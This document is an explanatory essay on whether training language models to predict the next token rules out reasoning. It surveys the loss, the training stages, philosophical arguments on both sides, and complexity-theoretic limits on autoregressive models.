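# Does next-token prediction show that language models cannot reason?

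## What next-token prediction is, and what is meant by reasoning

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text, or token, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers begin by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. Some critics conclude that a language model only continues text in plausible ways and cannot really reason. Others reply that many reasoning problems can be written so that the next token is the answer, so the training method doesn't settle whether models can reason. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "next-token prediction" and "reasoning" each have several meanings.

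In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a guessing game that was a forerunner of next-token prediction. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it letter by letter, hearing the right letter after each miss. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that the guesser needs most help at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations would fit. They present the first stage of training a language model as much the same game, except that after each miss the training procedure also changes the model's weights to make the right continuation more probable next time.

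### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens using a vocabulary that developers fix before training starts. Most English tokens are roughly words, but the tokenizer splits other languages into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

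For each context, the model returns a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of an entire text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The following invented probabilities are what a model might give for the sentence "Seven plus five is twelve", counting each word as one token.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Minus the natural log of that probability |
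|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| plus | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| five | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| twelve | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The product of the middle column is 0.00002, and that is the probability the model gives to the sentence. In general,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences whatever. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call it the most tempting defence of the method: whatever distribution one would like a model to have, some next-token predictor has exactly that distribution. The rule does not say whether training will find that predictor.

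Training works on the right-hand column. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down by adjusting the weights, and here it is the cross-entropy loss. In its general form this loss compares two distributions, the predicted one and the correct one. For text the "correct" distribution puts probability 1 on the token that actually came next and 0 on everything else, so, as Jurafsky and Martin show, all the terms drop out except minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Averaged over the text, the loss is

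−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

In the example, the average loss is 10.82 divided by 5, or about 2.16. A model that gave "twelve" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would lower the average to about 2.05. Most of the loss would remain, because nobody can tell that a sentence will open with "Seven" when there is no text before it.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, not on how the model computed it. If one model gives "twelve" a probability of 0.9 after "seven plus five is" because the phrase appeared ten thousand times in its training data, and another gives it the same probability by adding the numbers, both have the same loss on that token.

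### Predicting in training and generating in use

During training, the model always predicts the next token from the true text, a procedure called teacher forcing. Suppose that after "Seven plus five is" it gives its highest probability to "eleven". This error raises the loss, but the model still makes its next prediction from "Seven plus five is twelve", because the procedure supplies the real token rather than the one the model would have written.

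When someone uses the model, a program turns their prompt into tokens and runs them through the network. It picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response. This is called autoregressive generation. There is no true text to use in place of the model's output, so if "eleven" comes out, everything that follows depends on it.

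How the program picks a token is a separate choice. It can always take the most probable token, draw one at random according to the probabilities, or first sharpen the distribution with a setting called temperature. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, with no change in the weights. One wrong answer is therefore a sample from the model and may be a poor guide to the model's distribution. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) puts this distinction between a sample and the distribution among the four that public debate most needs.

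"Next-token prediction" can mean either teacher forcing or autoregressive generation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that confusing the two has hurt the debate. A well-known objection to generation is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 percent. This objection assumes that training has produced a predictor that is right 99 times in 100 when its input is correct, and such a predictor might still be useful with an added procedure that checks for errors and backtracks. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry instead that, on some problems, the true earlier tokens supplied in teacher forcing give away so much of the answer that the model never learns to find it unaided, so training doesn't produce an accurate predictor.

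### The stages of training

A finished language model has gone through several stages of training, and only some of them use the actual next token as the target. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages: pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Pretraining applies the procedure described so far to as many as tens of trillions of tokens, mainly from the web, and produces a base model. Developers often add mid-training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as training on a further 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, science and code. The model is still predicting what comes next in existing text during this stage.

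A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be what the user wanted. An early GPT model, prompted with "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. It uses the same cross-entropy loss, computed only on the response tokens. The target is still the actual next token in a text, but the text is now a demonstration written for training, sometimes by another language model.

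Preference alignment changes the training target to a comparison between whole responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and training makes the model favour that response over the other. The chosen response need not be good. In one pair from Jurafsky and Martin, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer is false but was judged better than a flat "Yes".

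Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves further from predicting existing text. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a checker evaluates the results, and training makes successful attempts more probable. For the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the checkers compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run code against test cases, giving a reward only if the code passes every test. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the objective as maximising the expected value of R(x), where R is the reward and x is a text sampled from the model. That formula does not refer to any token that a person wrote. For example, a word problem might ask how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8. If the checker looks only at the final number, any attempt that ends in 48 earns the reward, whatever its wording and even if that text has never existed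 before.

All training after the base model is called post-training. A finished model was therefore "trained to predict the next token" for most of its training, but not during post-training. Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to a model's abilities, which is an empirical question.

### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a language model "a next-token predictor" can be a claim about its training objective, its output, or its internal computation. As a claim about the training objective, it means that developers set the weights by lowering the cross-entropy loss on text. As a claim about output, it means that the model returns a distribution over the next token and produces text one token at a time. As a claim about internal computation, it usually means that the network holds only statistics about which words tend to follow which.

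The claims about objective and output are true by construction, though the claim about the objective is strictly true only of a base model, given the stages described above. The claim about output remains true after post-training. It also applies to agents, which are models that act by calling other programs, because a call to a search engine, for example, is a string of tokens that the surrounding software carries out.

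The claim about the inner computation does not follow from either. A table of word counts, like those engineers used for decades, outputs a probability distribution over next words. A pocket calculator could be modified to do the same, giving the correct sum a probability of 0.99 and spreading the rest over the vocabulary. Both are next-token predictors in the sense of output, but their inner workings have almost nothing in common. Finding out which of them a trained network resembles on a given problem requires examining its internals or testing it.

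Writers on different sides accept something close to this. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, calls it an "engineering fact" that such a model predicts the next token, and urges caution about describing its behavior as reasoning. But he also says that reverse-engineering the network and finding a mechanism faithful to logic would remove the doubt about a pure language model's arguments. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading of his earlier paper on which a model is "just" a next-token predictor. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict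 tokens, so that description alone cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at advising on whisking eggs.

### Three senses of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" is no better defined. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed the definitions that language researchers use and concluded that what they mean by the word "is not clear at all". It has at least three senses.

In the most permissive sense, reasoning means reaching correct conclusions on new problems, by whatever process. This is the sense that tests measure most directly. The problems must be new because a model can repeat a stored answer without working anything out.

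In a more demanding sense, reasoning is a process in which each step supports the next. Højer quotes a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang that describes using "evidence, arguments, and logic" to arrive at a conclusion. Modern models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer, but these steps may not be the process that produces it. Højer complains that researchers now call an output "reasoning" because of its format, and cites work in which even semantically invalid chains improved results on certain tasks. A model reasons in this sense only if the support between steps is part of what produces the answer, whether this happens in the written text or inside the network.

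In the strictest, formal sense, reasoning means following rules of inference regardless of what the premises are about or how familiar they look. In Shanahan's example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one need not know what a squirgle is to conclude this. Højer turns this definition into two measurable quantities, ε and δ. When a problem is rewritten in a way that preserves its logic, the model's distribution over next tokens should shift by at most a small amount ε. Where a rule such as modus ponens leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ in the context x. Both would be zero for a perfect formal reasoner. Højer thinks low values would make a model only a stable predictor, not a reasoner, and prefers the word "inference" to "reasoning". People also fall short of this standard. The psychologists Amos Tversky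 and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's choices change when the same options are worded differently.

A single paper can use all three senses. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". The novelty requirement is meant to rule out memorised solutions and imitated steps. The experiment, however, measures the accuracy of answers. The researchers turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and found that accuracy fell when the numbers changed. They conclude that current models are not capable of *formal* reasoning. Each of these choices may be defensible, but evidence about one sense of reasoning does not automatically apply to another.

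People and other programs can also reason in one of these senses but not another. A strong chess player may see the winning move in an unfamiliar position at once, with no steps to report. A doctor can argue carefully from symptom to diagnosis and still be swayed by a resemblance to last week's patient. A theorem-proving program follows its rules without error but may run for a year on a hard problem without finishing. So whether next-token prediction rules out reasoning can depend on which sense is meant. A model that makes mistakes when a problem's names or numbers change has failed the formal standard, yet it may still solve most of the new problems it is given.

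## The argument from the training objective and the replies to it

People who say that a language model "just predicts the next token" are often giving a short form of an argument from how developers train the model to what the model does. The full argument, including a step that usually goes unstated, has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of existing text.
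2. A model can meet this objective without reasoning.
3. Therefore a language model does not reason.

Even in this form, the conclusion doesn't follow. A student can pass a multiple-choice test by guessing, but that doesn't show that a student who passed was guessing. To conclude that models do not reason, a critic needs the stronger second premise that models in fact meet the objective without reasoning. To conclude that they cannot reason, the critic needs the premise that training on this objective could never produce a model that reasons. Either premise would complete the argument, but neither follows from the first premise, which only describes what developers did, so each needs separate support.

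Even the modest version of the second premise depends on how well the model has to predict. Memory is enough for "seven plus five is twelve", but there are 8.1 billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, and the training text will contain few of them. A model that only repeats sums it has read will predict the other answers badly, so to do better it needs a procedure that gives the right digits for new sums. Such a procedure is not recall, though it is still debatable whether it counts as reasoning.

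### Who makes the argument

The best-known source is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, quotes its argument that a language model's text has no "communicative intent" behind it and doesn't draw on any picture of the world or of what a reader is thinking, because the model never learned from actually communicating with anyone. This argument starts from training, but its conclusion is about meaning, so a critic needs a further step to show that language models cannot reason.

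Alex Grzankowski also co-wrote *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the 2024 paper with the baseball and baking models. Grzankowski and colleagues point out in it that calling a model a "stochastic parrot" is a different criticism from calling it a "next-token predictor". Parrots copy sounds without predicting words, while a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, be sensitive to what they mean.

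The writer Tyler Austin Harper made the argument to a general audience in The Atlantic in June 2025. Harper wrote that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The description of guessing, if it is right, might support "do not", but it gives no reason for "cannot". Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) quotes the article at length, mainly to object that current chatbots have had other training as well.

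Two papers from late 2025 make the case more carefully. In one, Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which here means a rule that assigns a probability distribution over the next token to every possible text up to some maximum length. Training brings these probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data. The loss does not require the model to treat logically equivalent texts alike, or to give a high probability to what follows by modus ponens. Højer therefore argues that when a model behaves logically, it is reproducing regularities in what people wrote, and that the only logic involved is "the logic of the data".

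The description is accurate, but it applies to too many programs to support the conclusion. Any program that reads a text of limited length and returns the next symbol is a Markov kernel, and that includes a theorem prover, just as a modified pocket calculator counted as a next-token predictor. The description also doesn't imply that the model looks up its answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of possible contexts has about 4,700 digits. No machine could store a table of that size, so the network has to compute each distribution, and calling it a kernel doesn't specify how. Højer grants that the simple Markov models in the paper are much less expressive than modern networks, and asks whether the added complexity should change how we describe what they do.

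Højer is also right that the loss doesn't require logical structure, but the point is limited because the loss doesn't require grammatical sentences either. Models still write grammatical sentences, because learning grammar improves their predictions. They may or may not be able to learn logic in the same way, and Højer says it is not known whether language models can enforce logical structure even in principle.

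Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply the argument to abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They argue that language models have a "stochastic core", meaning that the models draw tokens from learned probabilities, and only appear to perform abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, then settle on the battery. On their account, a mechanic who gave this answer would have weighed two explanations, whereas the model reproduces the usual form of the many accounts of car trouble in its training data, including the verdict. Similarly, a person who sees smoke infers a fire, while a model given the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire".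 They extend the argument to newer models that write long chains of thought before answering, because these chains also consist of predicted tokens.

The car example can't settle the matter, because a system that actually compared the two explanations could write the same words. Floridi and colleagues choose between these accounts mainly by looking at how models learn and generate text, but whether that rules out reasoning is the point in dispute. Their treatment of test results has a similar weakness. When models outperform people, they suggest that the models may have met many similar problems in training, and when models fail on altered problems, they take this as a sign that the models never grasped the underlying reasoning. Either explanation may be right in a particular case, but if pattern-matching is to explain both success and failure, its defenders need to say beforehand which problems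 it cannot solve. Floridi and colleagues do grant that models can recombine known pieces in new ways, which they prefer to call statistical inference.

### Superfluity and exclusion

Grzankowski and colleagues offer the most detailed analysis of arguments of this kind, which they call etiological because they appeal to causes. When a model's behaviour seems to be evidence of a mental ability, the critic cites the causes of that behaviour to argue that it is not evidence after all. Those causes can be the model's training or the mechanism that produces a particular answer.

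They also distinguish two ways the history might cancel the evidence. In a superfluity argument, reasoning could explain the behaviour, but there is no need to assume it because the history already explains everything. In an exclusion argument, a system with this history is the wrong kind of thing to reason, so reasoning isn't even a possible explanation. Their examples concern consciousness, meaning, belief and pain. For reasoning, the four combinations might look like this.

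| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | The model has read a huge number of solved problems, and that is enough to explain its correct answers. | People learn to reason by acting in the world and arguing with each other, and the model has only read. |
| Appeal to mechanism | The model multiplies matrices and outputs a likely token, and that is enough to explain its correct answers. | To reason is to follow rules of inference, and a network of weights contains no such rules. |

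A superfluity argument must first establish that the two explanations compete, so that anyone who accepts one must reject the other. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they do. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella because she heard that it would rain. A neuroscientist could in principle describe the same event as a series of signals in her brain and muscles, but few people would conclude that Anna had no reason for taking it. A critic who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must therefore say the same about neurons or explain why the two cases differ. Some philosophers do say the same about neurons and think brain science will one day replace talk of beliefs, but most critics of language models don't want to go that far.

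In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that understanding a system that processes information requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. Engineers know a language model's parts very well, and they tend to think they know the problem because they chose the loss. Yet Keller and Eisenmann note that many of these models' abilities have surprised people who knew the objective, the data and the architecture. If reasoning is a matter of procedure, the training objective does not settle whether a model reasons, because it does not specify the procedure the model uses.

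The critic must also show that the explanation from training is the better one. Critics usually argue that it is simpler because it doesn't assume any mental abilities. But simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation only when the two are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that these are not. In one kind of test, a character puts a toy in a box, someone moves it while she is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. If the model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability. The fact that developers trained it to predict the next token doesn't tell us whether it will pass them, because that fact is compatible with any result, just as "it is all matter in motion" is compatible with anything a person might do.

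A critic might answer that the explanation from training does make a prediction, that the model will fail when someone changes the details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. Developers could have trained either a superficial model or a capable one on the same objective. I think this reply works against an appeal to training alone, but the critic could still specify the superficial pattern. A specific account would make predictions and compete with reasoning as an explanation. It would also be a hypothesis about what the model has learned, and would rely little on the training objective.

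### A sum and a syllogism

The central reply in *Deflating Deflationism* is that "next token prediction on broad data" covers many different tasks, though it sounds like the name of one. Grzankowski and colleagues call the phrase a "maximally general description" of the training objective, and they give two examples of the tasks it includes.

In the first example, the training text contains "2 + 2 = 4" and the model must predict what follows the equals sign. The loss on that token is lowest if the model puts all its probability on "4", so the best prediction is also the correct answer to the sum.

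The second example is an unfinished syllogism: "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The next word, "mortal", completes the conclusion that follows from the premises. Broad training data contain many similar cases, such as the total at the foot of an invoice or the winning move in an annotated chess game. So it is odd to say that a model is predicting tokens instead of doing arithmetic or logic, when arithmetic and logic are part of what it has to predict. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but they claim that nothing about this kind of training shows that it can't.

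Shanahan first wrote of tasks being "reduced to" next-token prediction and later changed the wording to "cast as", which fits this reply. Saying that chess reduces to predicting text suggests that chess was simple all along, while casting it as predicting text means only that moves can be written down, and finding a good one is as hard as before. Shanahan made the correction after Grzankowski, Downes and Forber had used him as a leading example of the "just next-token" view. He denies being a reductionist and says that his subject is how people should use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy. When he writes that models do not "literally" have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them. He thinks it becomes more appropriate as engineers build the model into systems that can see, look things up and act.

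The reply shows that one can pose reasoning tasks as prediction, but not that a model which predicts well has learned to reason. The syllogism is a good test of whether a model has. "Socrates is mortal" is so familiar that a model could simply have stored it, so it is better to use Shanahan's invented words. A model might have learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data without carrying out the intended reasoning, such as repeating whatever word comes after the first "are".

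| Text to continue | What follows logically | What the shortcut gives |
|---|---|---|
| All squirgles are splonky. Gilfred is a squirgle. Therefore Gilfred is | splonky | splonky |
| No squirgles are splonky. Gilfred is a squirgle. Therefore Gilfred is | not splonky | splonky |
| All squirgles are splonky. Gilfred is not splonky. Therefore Gilfred is | not a squirgle | splonky |

If nearly all the syllogisms in the training text look like the first row, the shortcut predicts them almost perfectly, and replacing it would barely lower the loss. If the other two forms are common, the shortcut often fails, and a model that handles all three will have a lower loss. What the model learns therefore depends on the data, on which rules training finds easily, and on how much these tokens contribute to the total loss. In the sentence about seven plus five, the answer accounted for only a small part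 of the loss, so a model can lower its average loss a good deal without getting any better at arithmetic.

Completing a pattern is sometimes hard to distinguish from following a rule. Shanahan describes a prompt that turns "brink, brank" into "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" into "spluffy", then stops after "crick, crack". The likely continuation is "cruck". To produce it, a model must change a vowel and keep everything else, whatever the word, which looks much like applying a formal rule. Shanahan thinks training could plausibly produce a fairly general ability of this kind, and that this ability could solve reasoning problems when the prompt shows worked examples. He cautions, however, that completing a pattern is not guaranteed to preserve truth.

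Grzankowski and colleagues admit that explanations from training sometimes compete with mental ones. If a model says that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training data, written by people who felt it, may fully explain the statement without supposing that the model feels anything. A model can't copy the answer to a new problem in this way, because the answer isn't in the training data. This difference supports the case for reasoning only when the problem really is new, so much of the dispute is about what the training data contained.

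### Whether reasoning needs a particular history

A critic who argues that language models cannot reason must show that reasoning requires some specific condition and that the models don't meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics usually fail to show either. Bender and colleagues assert that a language model has no representation of its reader's mind, but predicting what people write may be easier for a system that represents what they want and believe. Later training on human preferences may make such representations more likely. Whether a model does represent these things is a factual question that can't be settled from its training history. Cognitive scientists also still disagree about whether even consciousness requires a body, so a critic who relies on a condition like embodiment is relying on a disputed theory.

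The exclusion argument has an additional problem when applied to formal reasoning. Shanahan doubts that we should ascribe beliefs to a bare language model, because it has no access to a world it could check its words against. But he says this objection doesn't carry over to formal reasoning, which doesn't depend on what the premises are about.

The objection has more force for reasoning about causes. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses a version by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that people have expectations about what causes what, and so can reject a claim as impossible even when the data seem to favour it. A language model, they argue, has only the data, so it can't distinguish two cases that are described in similar words but have different causes. Kempt and Lavie take this difference seriously, but doubt that it limits models as much as the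 argument implies, since newer models can correct themselves partway through a problem. Floridi and colleagues, who side with the critics, concede that models can often answer causal questions correctly because text contains so much about causes.

Shanahan also imagines a language model built without next-token training. An enormous number of human raters read random strings of tokens and reward the ones they like. At first they can reward only fragments such as "the cat", then phrases, then whole sentences. After an absurdly long time, the model would have abilities comparable to those of an ordinary one. Shanahan means the example to show that training on human preferences doesn't change what a language model basically is, but it also challenges any argument that a model can't reason because of how it was trained. If two models behave alike and only one was trained to predict the next token,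 it would be strange to say that only that one can't reason. A critic could insist that neither can, but would then need grounds other than next-token prediction.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* makes a different argument, based on function. On one influential account, a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, so its function changed. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the basic product has stayed much the same, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". They say language models are like Play-Doh, because developers go on to train them to answer questions and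 give advice.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that a model's first objective permanently determines what it is, but it depends entirely on the later training. A base model that people use to solve problems would be like WD-40, and by the paper's own standard it would be just a next-token predictor. A critic can also deny that later training changes anything essential. One reader replied to Piper that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution.

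A deeper difficulty is that function and ability are different things. WD-40 lubricates, whatever its makers had in mind. If the question is whether a model *can* reason, its design history settles very little. WD-40 is also a better example than Play-Doh for someone who thinks models can reason, because it is good at something nobody designed it to do.

The same paper questions why critics stop at tokens, when they could go further down and call a language model a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic on arrays. Hardly anyone says this, because it leaves out what the arithmetic achieves. The paper argues that "just a next-token predictor" leaves out too much in the same way, and compares it with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only things on which natural selection acts. Biologists found that they also needed to study whole genomes and organisms to explain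 how evolution works. Likewise, to explain why a model writes a sensible paragraph, one has to describe how it relates many tokens to each other.

A critic can accept nearly all of this. The higher level the paper describes is a network of associations among tokens, and Floridi and colleagues say that models have association in place of reasoning. The paper also supports its comparison by citing a formal similarity between natural selection and reinforcement learning, but pretraining isn't reinforcement learning because it doesn't reward the model's own attempts.

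### Evolution and the predicting brain

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the critics confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, partly by giving them ways of learning from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most important of these is prediction, in which the brain keeps guessing its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. On this account, children learn to add partly because addition helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this is oversimplified, but people doing a sum are thinking about the sum, not about reproduction or predicting their next sensation. He argues that next-token prediction shaped the model in the same way, and that what happens inside the model need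 not look like guessing the next word.

The comparison with evolution refutes a general principle the critic might use, that a process that never aims at reasoning can't produce it. Natural selection favors only reproduction, yet it produced people who prove theorems. It also produced moss and jellyfish, which reproduce very successfully without reasoning. So an objective that doesn't include reasoning can lead to it, but can also be met in other ways. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that the same is true of next-token prediction in language models.

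A critic can also object that animals act and suffer the consequences of their mistakes, while a model in pretraining learns from text written by others and not from the results of its own choices. Alexander concedes that the comparison is "slightly off" for another reason. Evolution corresponds to the companies that design the models, and next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a brain, so predictive coding is the closer parallel. Alexander calls this parallel close but not exact, and it depends on a theory of the brain that may be wrong or incomplete. Even if the theory is right, brains and models may learn different things, because brains predict sights and sounds and models predict text. Alexander accepts that such differences could matter but thinks critics have to argue for each one, and saying that one system reasons while the other "simply predicts" is not such an argument.

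### Reasoning as a kind of process

The critics' best answer is that reasoning is a kind of process, so a correct output doesn't show that a system has reasoned. A book that listed every logic puzzle anyone will ever set, with the solutions, would always be right, but it wouldn't be reasoning. Likewise, a system that correctly predicts the last word of a syllogism may not have drawn the conclusion. Floridi and colleagues think that when a model and a person arrive at the same hypothesis, this difference may not matter for the hypothesis itself. They think it does matter for justification, because a person who has weighed the evidence has grounds for the answer that a lucky guesser lacks.

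This raises the question of which processes count as inference. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, compare three philosophical accounts. For Paul Boghossian, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that a transition between thoughts follow a rule that is built into the mind and applies to the form of the thoughts, whether or not the thinker is aware of it. A mind can have such a rule even if it often fails to follow it because other things interfere.

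Cameron Buckner requires even less for inference. Lions in one African reserve have learned that giraffes, normally too dangerous to hunt, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, a lioness who recognises a new situation as one of this kind is making an inference, even though she relies on similarity rather than a formal rule.

A language model might fail Boghossian's test and pass Buckner's. To apply Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, someone would have to find out whether the network contains rules of the right kind. The training objective doesn't settle whether the model can reason on any of these three accounts. Floridi and colleagues say that a model works by association, but that isn't decisive either, since Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association.

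Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they think only by association, but their argument differs from that of the other critics. Inferences, they say, respond to reasons, while associations change only by other means. Someone who believes that a shop is open because of a sign on the door will change their mind on learning that the sign is old. Someone who became afraid of dogs after a bite may stay afraid however good the arguments are. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that a model's transitions change only in the ways that associations do. Whether or not they are right, this is a claim about how models respond, and one can test it without mentioning their training objective.

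Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models don't think, because a thinker must be mostly rational and a model wouldn't be. They said that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns of tokens, and that such beliefs can't support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues also argue, in reply, that a bad inference is still an inference, so mistakes don't by themselves show that a model isn't reasoning. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's proof still thinks the student reasoned, though badly.

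Kempt and Lavie dispute that reasoning requires a special kind of process. They accept that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of early language models, but say that newer models write out steps, use them to reach further steps, and sometimes notice and repair their own errors. They argue that reasoning can be "purely behavioral", so a system that imitates the way people think through a problem, and gets new results by doing so, is reasoning. People often work like this too, using methods that they learned by copying others and couldn't justify if asked. Still, Kempt and Lavie describe the models' reasoning as brittle, and say that it lacks common sense and a connection to the world.

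Whether a simulation of something is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A flight simulator doesn't take anyone anywhere, but a program that simulates long division on paper, digit by digit, finds the quotient. Reasoning seems closer to long division, at least when each step depends on the ones before it. That condition makes reasoning depend partly on how a system gets its answers. So does Kempt and Lavie's own definition, on which reasoning means solving problems or producing new information through "one's own intellectual capacity". The definition excludes the book of puzzle solutions because the book has no such capacity and so can't get its answers that way.

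Kempt and Lavie also report a finding that is awkward for their view. On some tasks, models did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written steps, but failed with neither. The extra tokens evidently let the network do more computation. But imitating human thinking can't have been what solved those problems, because the filler didn't imitate it.

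## Mathematical results on what next-token predictors can represent and learn

Theorists have studied how extra tokens add to what a network can compute. Their results bear on the strongest premise a critic could use, that training on next-token prediction could never produce a model that reasons. This premise raises three separate questions, and people often quote a theorem about one as if it answered another. The first is whether any setting of the weights gives the right next-token probabilities for a reasoning task. The second is whether training can find such a setting if it exists. The third is whether the text that developers collect from the web contains what training would need.

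### What a next-token predictor can represent

The chain rule of probability implies that any distribution over sequences, including one of flawless proofs, can be matched by some next-token predictor. But "predictor" here means any rule that assigns probabilities to the next token, however long the rule takes to compute. A real model has a limited size and spends a limited time on each token, so it can't match some distributions.

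Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". To continue it correctly, a model has to factor the number. A simple program could write endless sentences of this kind without factoring anything, by picking some primes, multiplying them, and printing the product before the factors. A predictor must recover the factors from the product. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method can factor the product of two very large random primes, so a language model will fail at such sentences once the numbers are long enough. If the sentences gave the factors before the product, every token would be manageable.

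Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). Their proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. For example, "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" is true when A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Checking such a text is quick, but finding the values for a long formula is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly for every formula.

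The proof depends on encoding a whole satisfiability problem in one next-token probability. One simple way to do this is to add a new variable S to any formula F, making "not S, or F". The new formula always has a solution, because S can be 0, but it has a solution with S = 1 only if F has a solution. If the formula is followed by one of its solutions, starting with the value of S, the probability that this first value is 1 is above zero exactly when F can be satisfied. Any model that gets this probability right has therefore determined whether F can be satisfied.

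Most computer scientists believe that no family of reasonably small programs solves satisfiability for formulas of every length. If they are right, no standard language model, however much it is trained, can compute all these probabilities unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Lin and colleagues also showed that even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is infeasible.

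This limit doesn't separate prediction from reasoning, because a person or a theorem prover given the same formulas would face it too. The difficulty specific to next-token prediction is that predicting a text can be harder than checking it. A program that reads the whole text can easily check whether the values fit the formula, but a model working from left to right has to make its predictions before it sees the values. Lin and colleagues point out that the model could avoid this problem by writing hidden tokens first. It could choose the values there and then write a formula that they satisfy. Hidden tokens help less when somebody else supplies the formula, since the model still has to search for the values.

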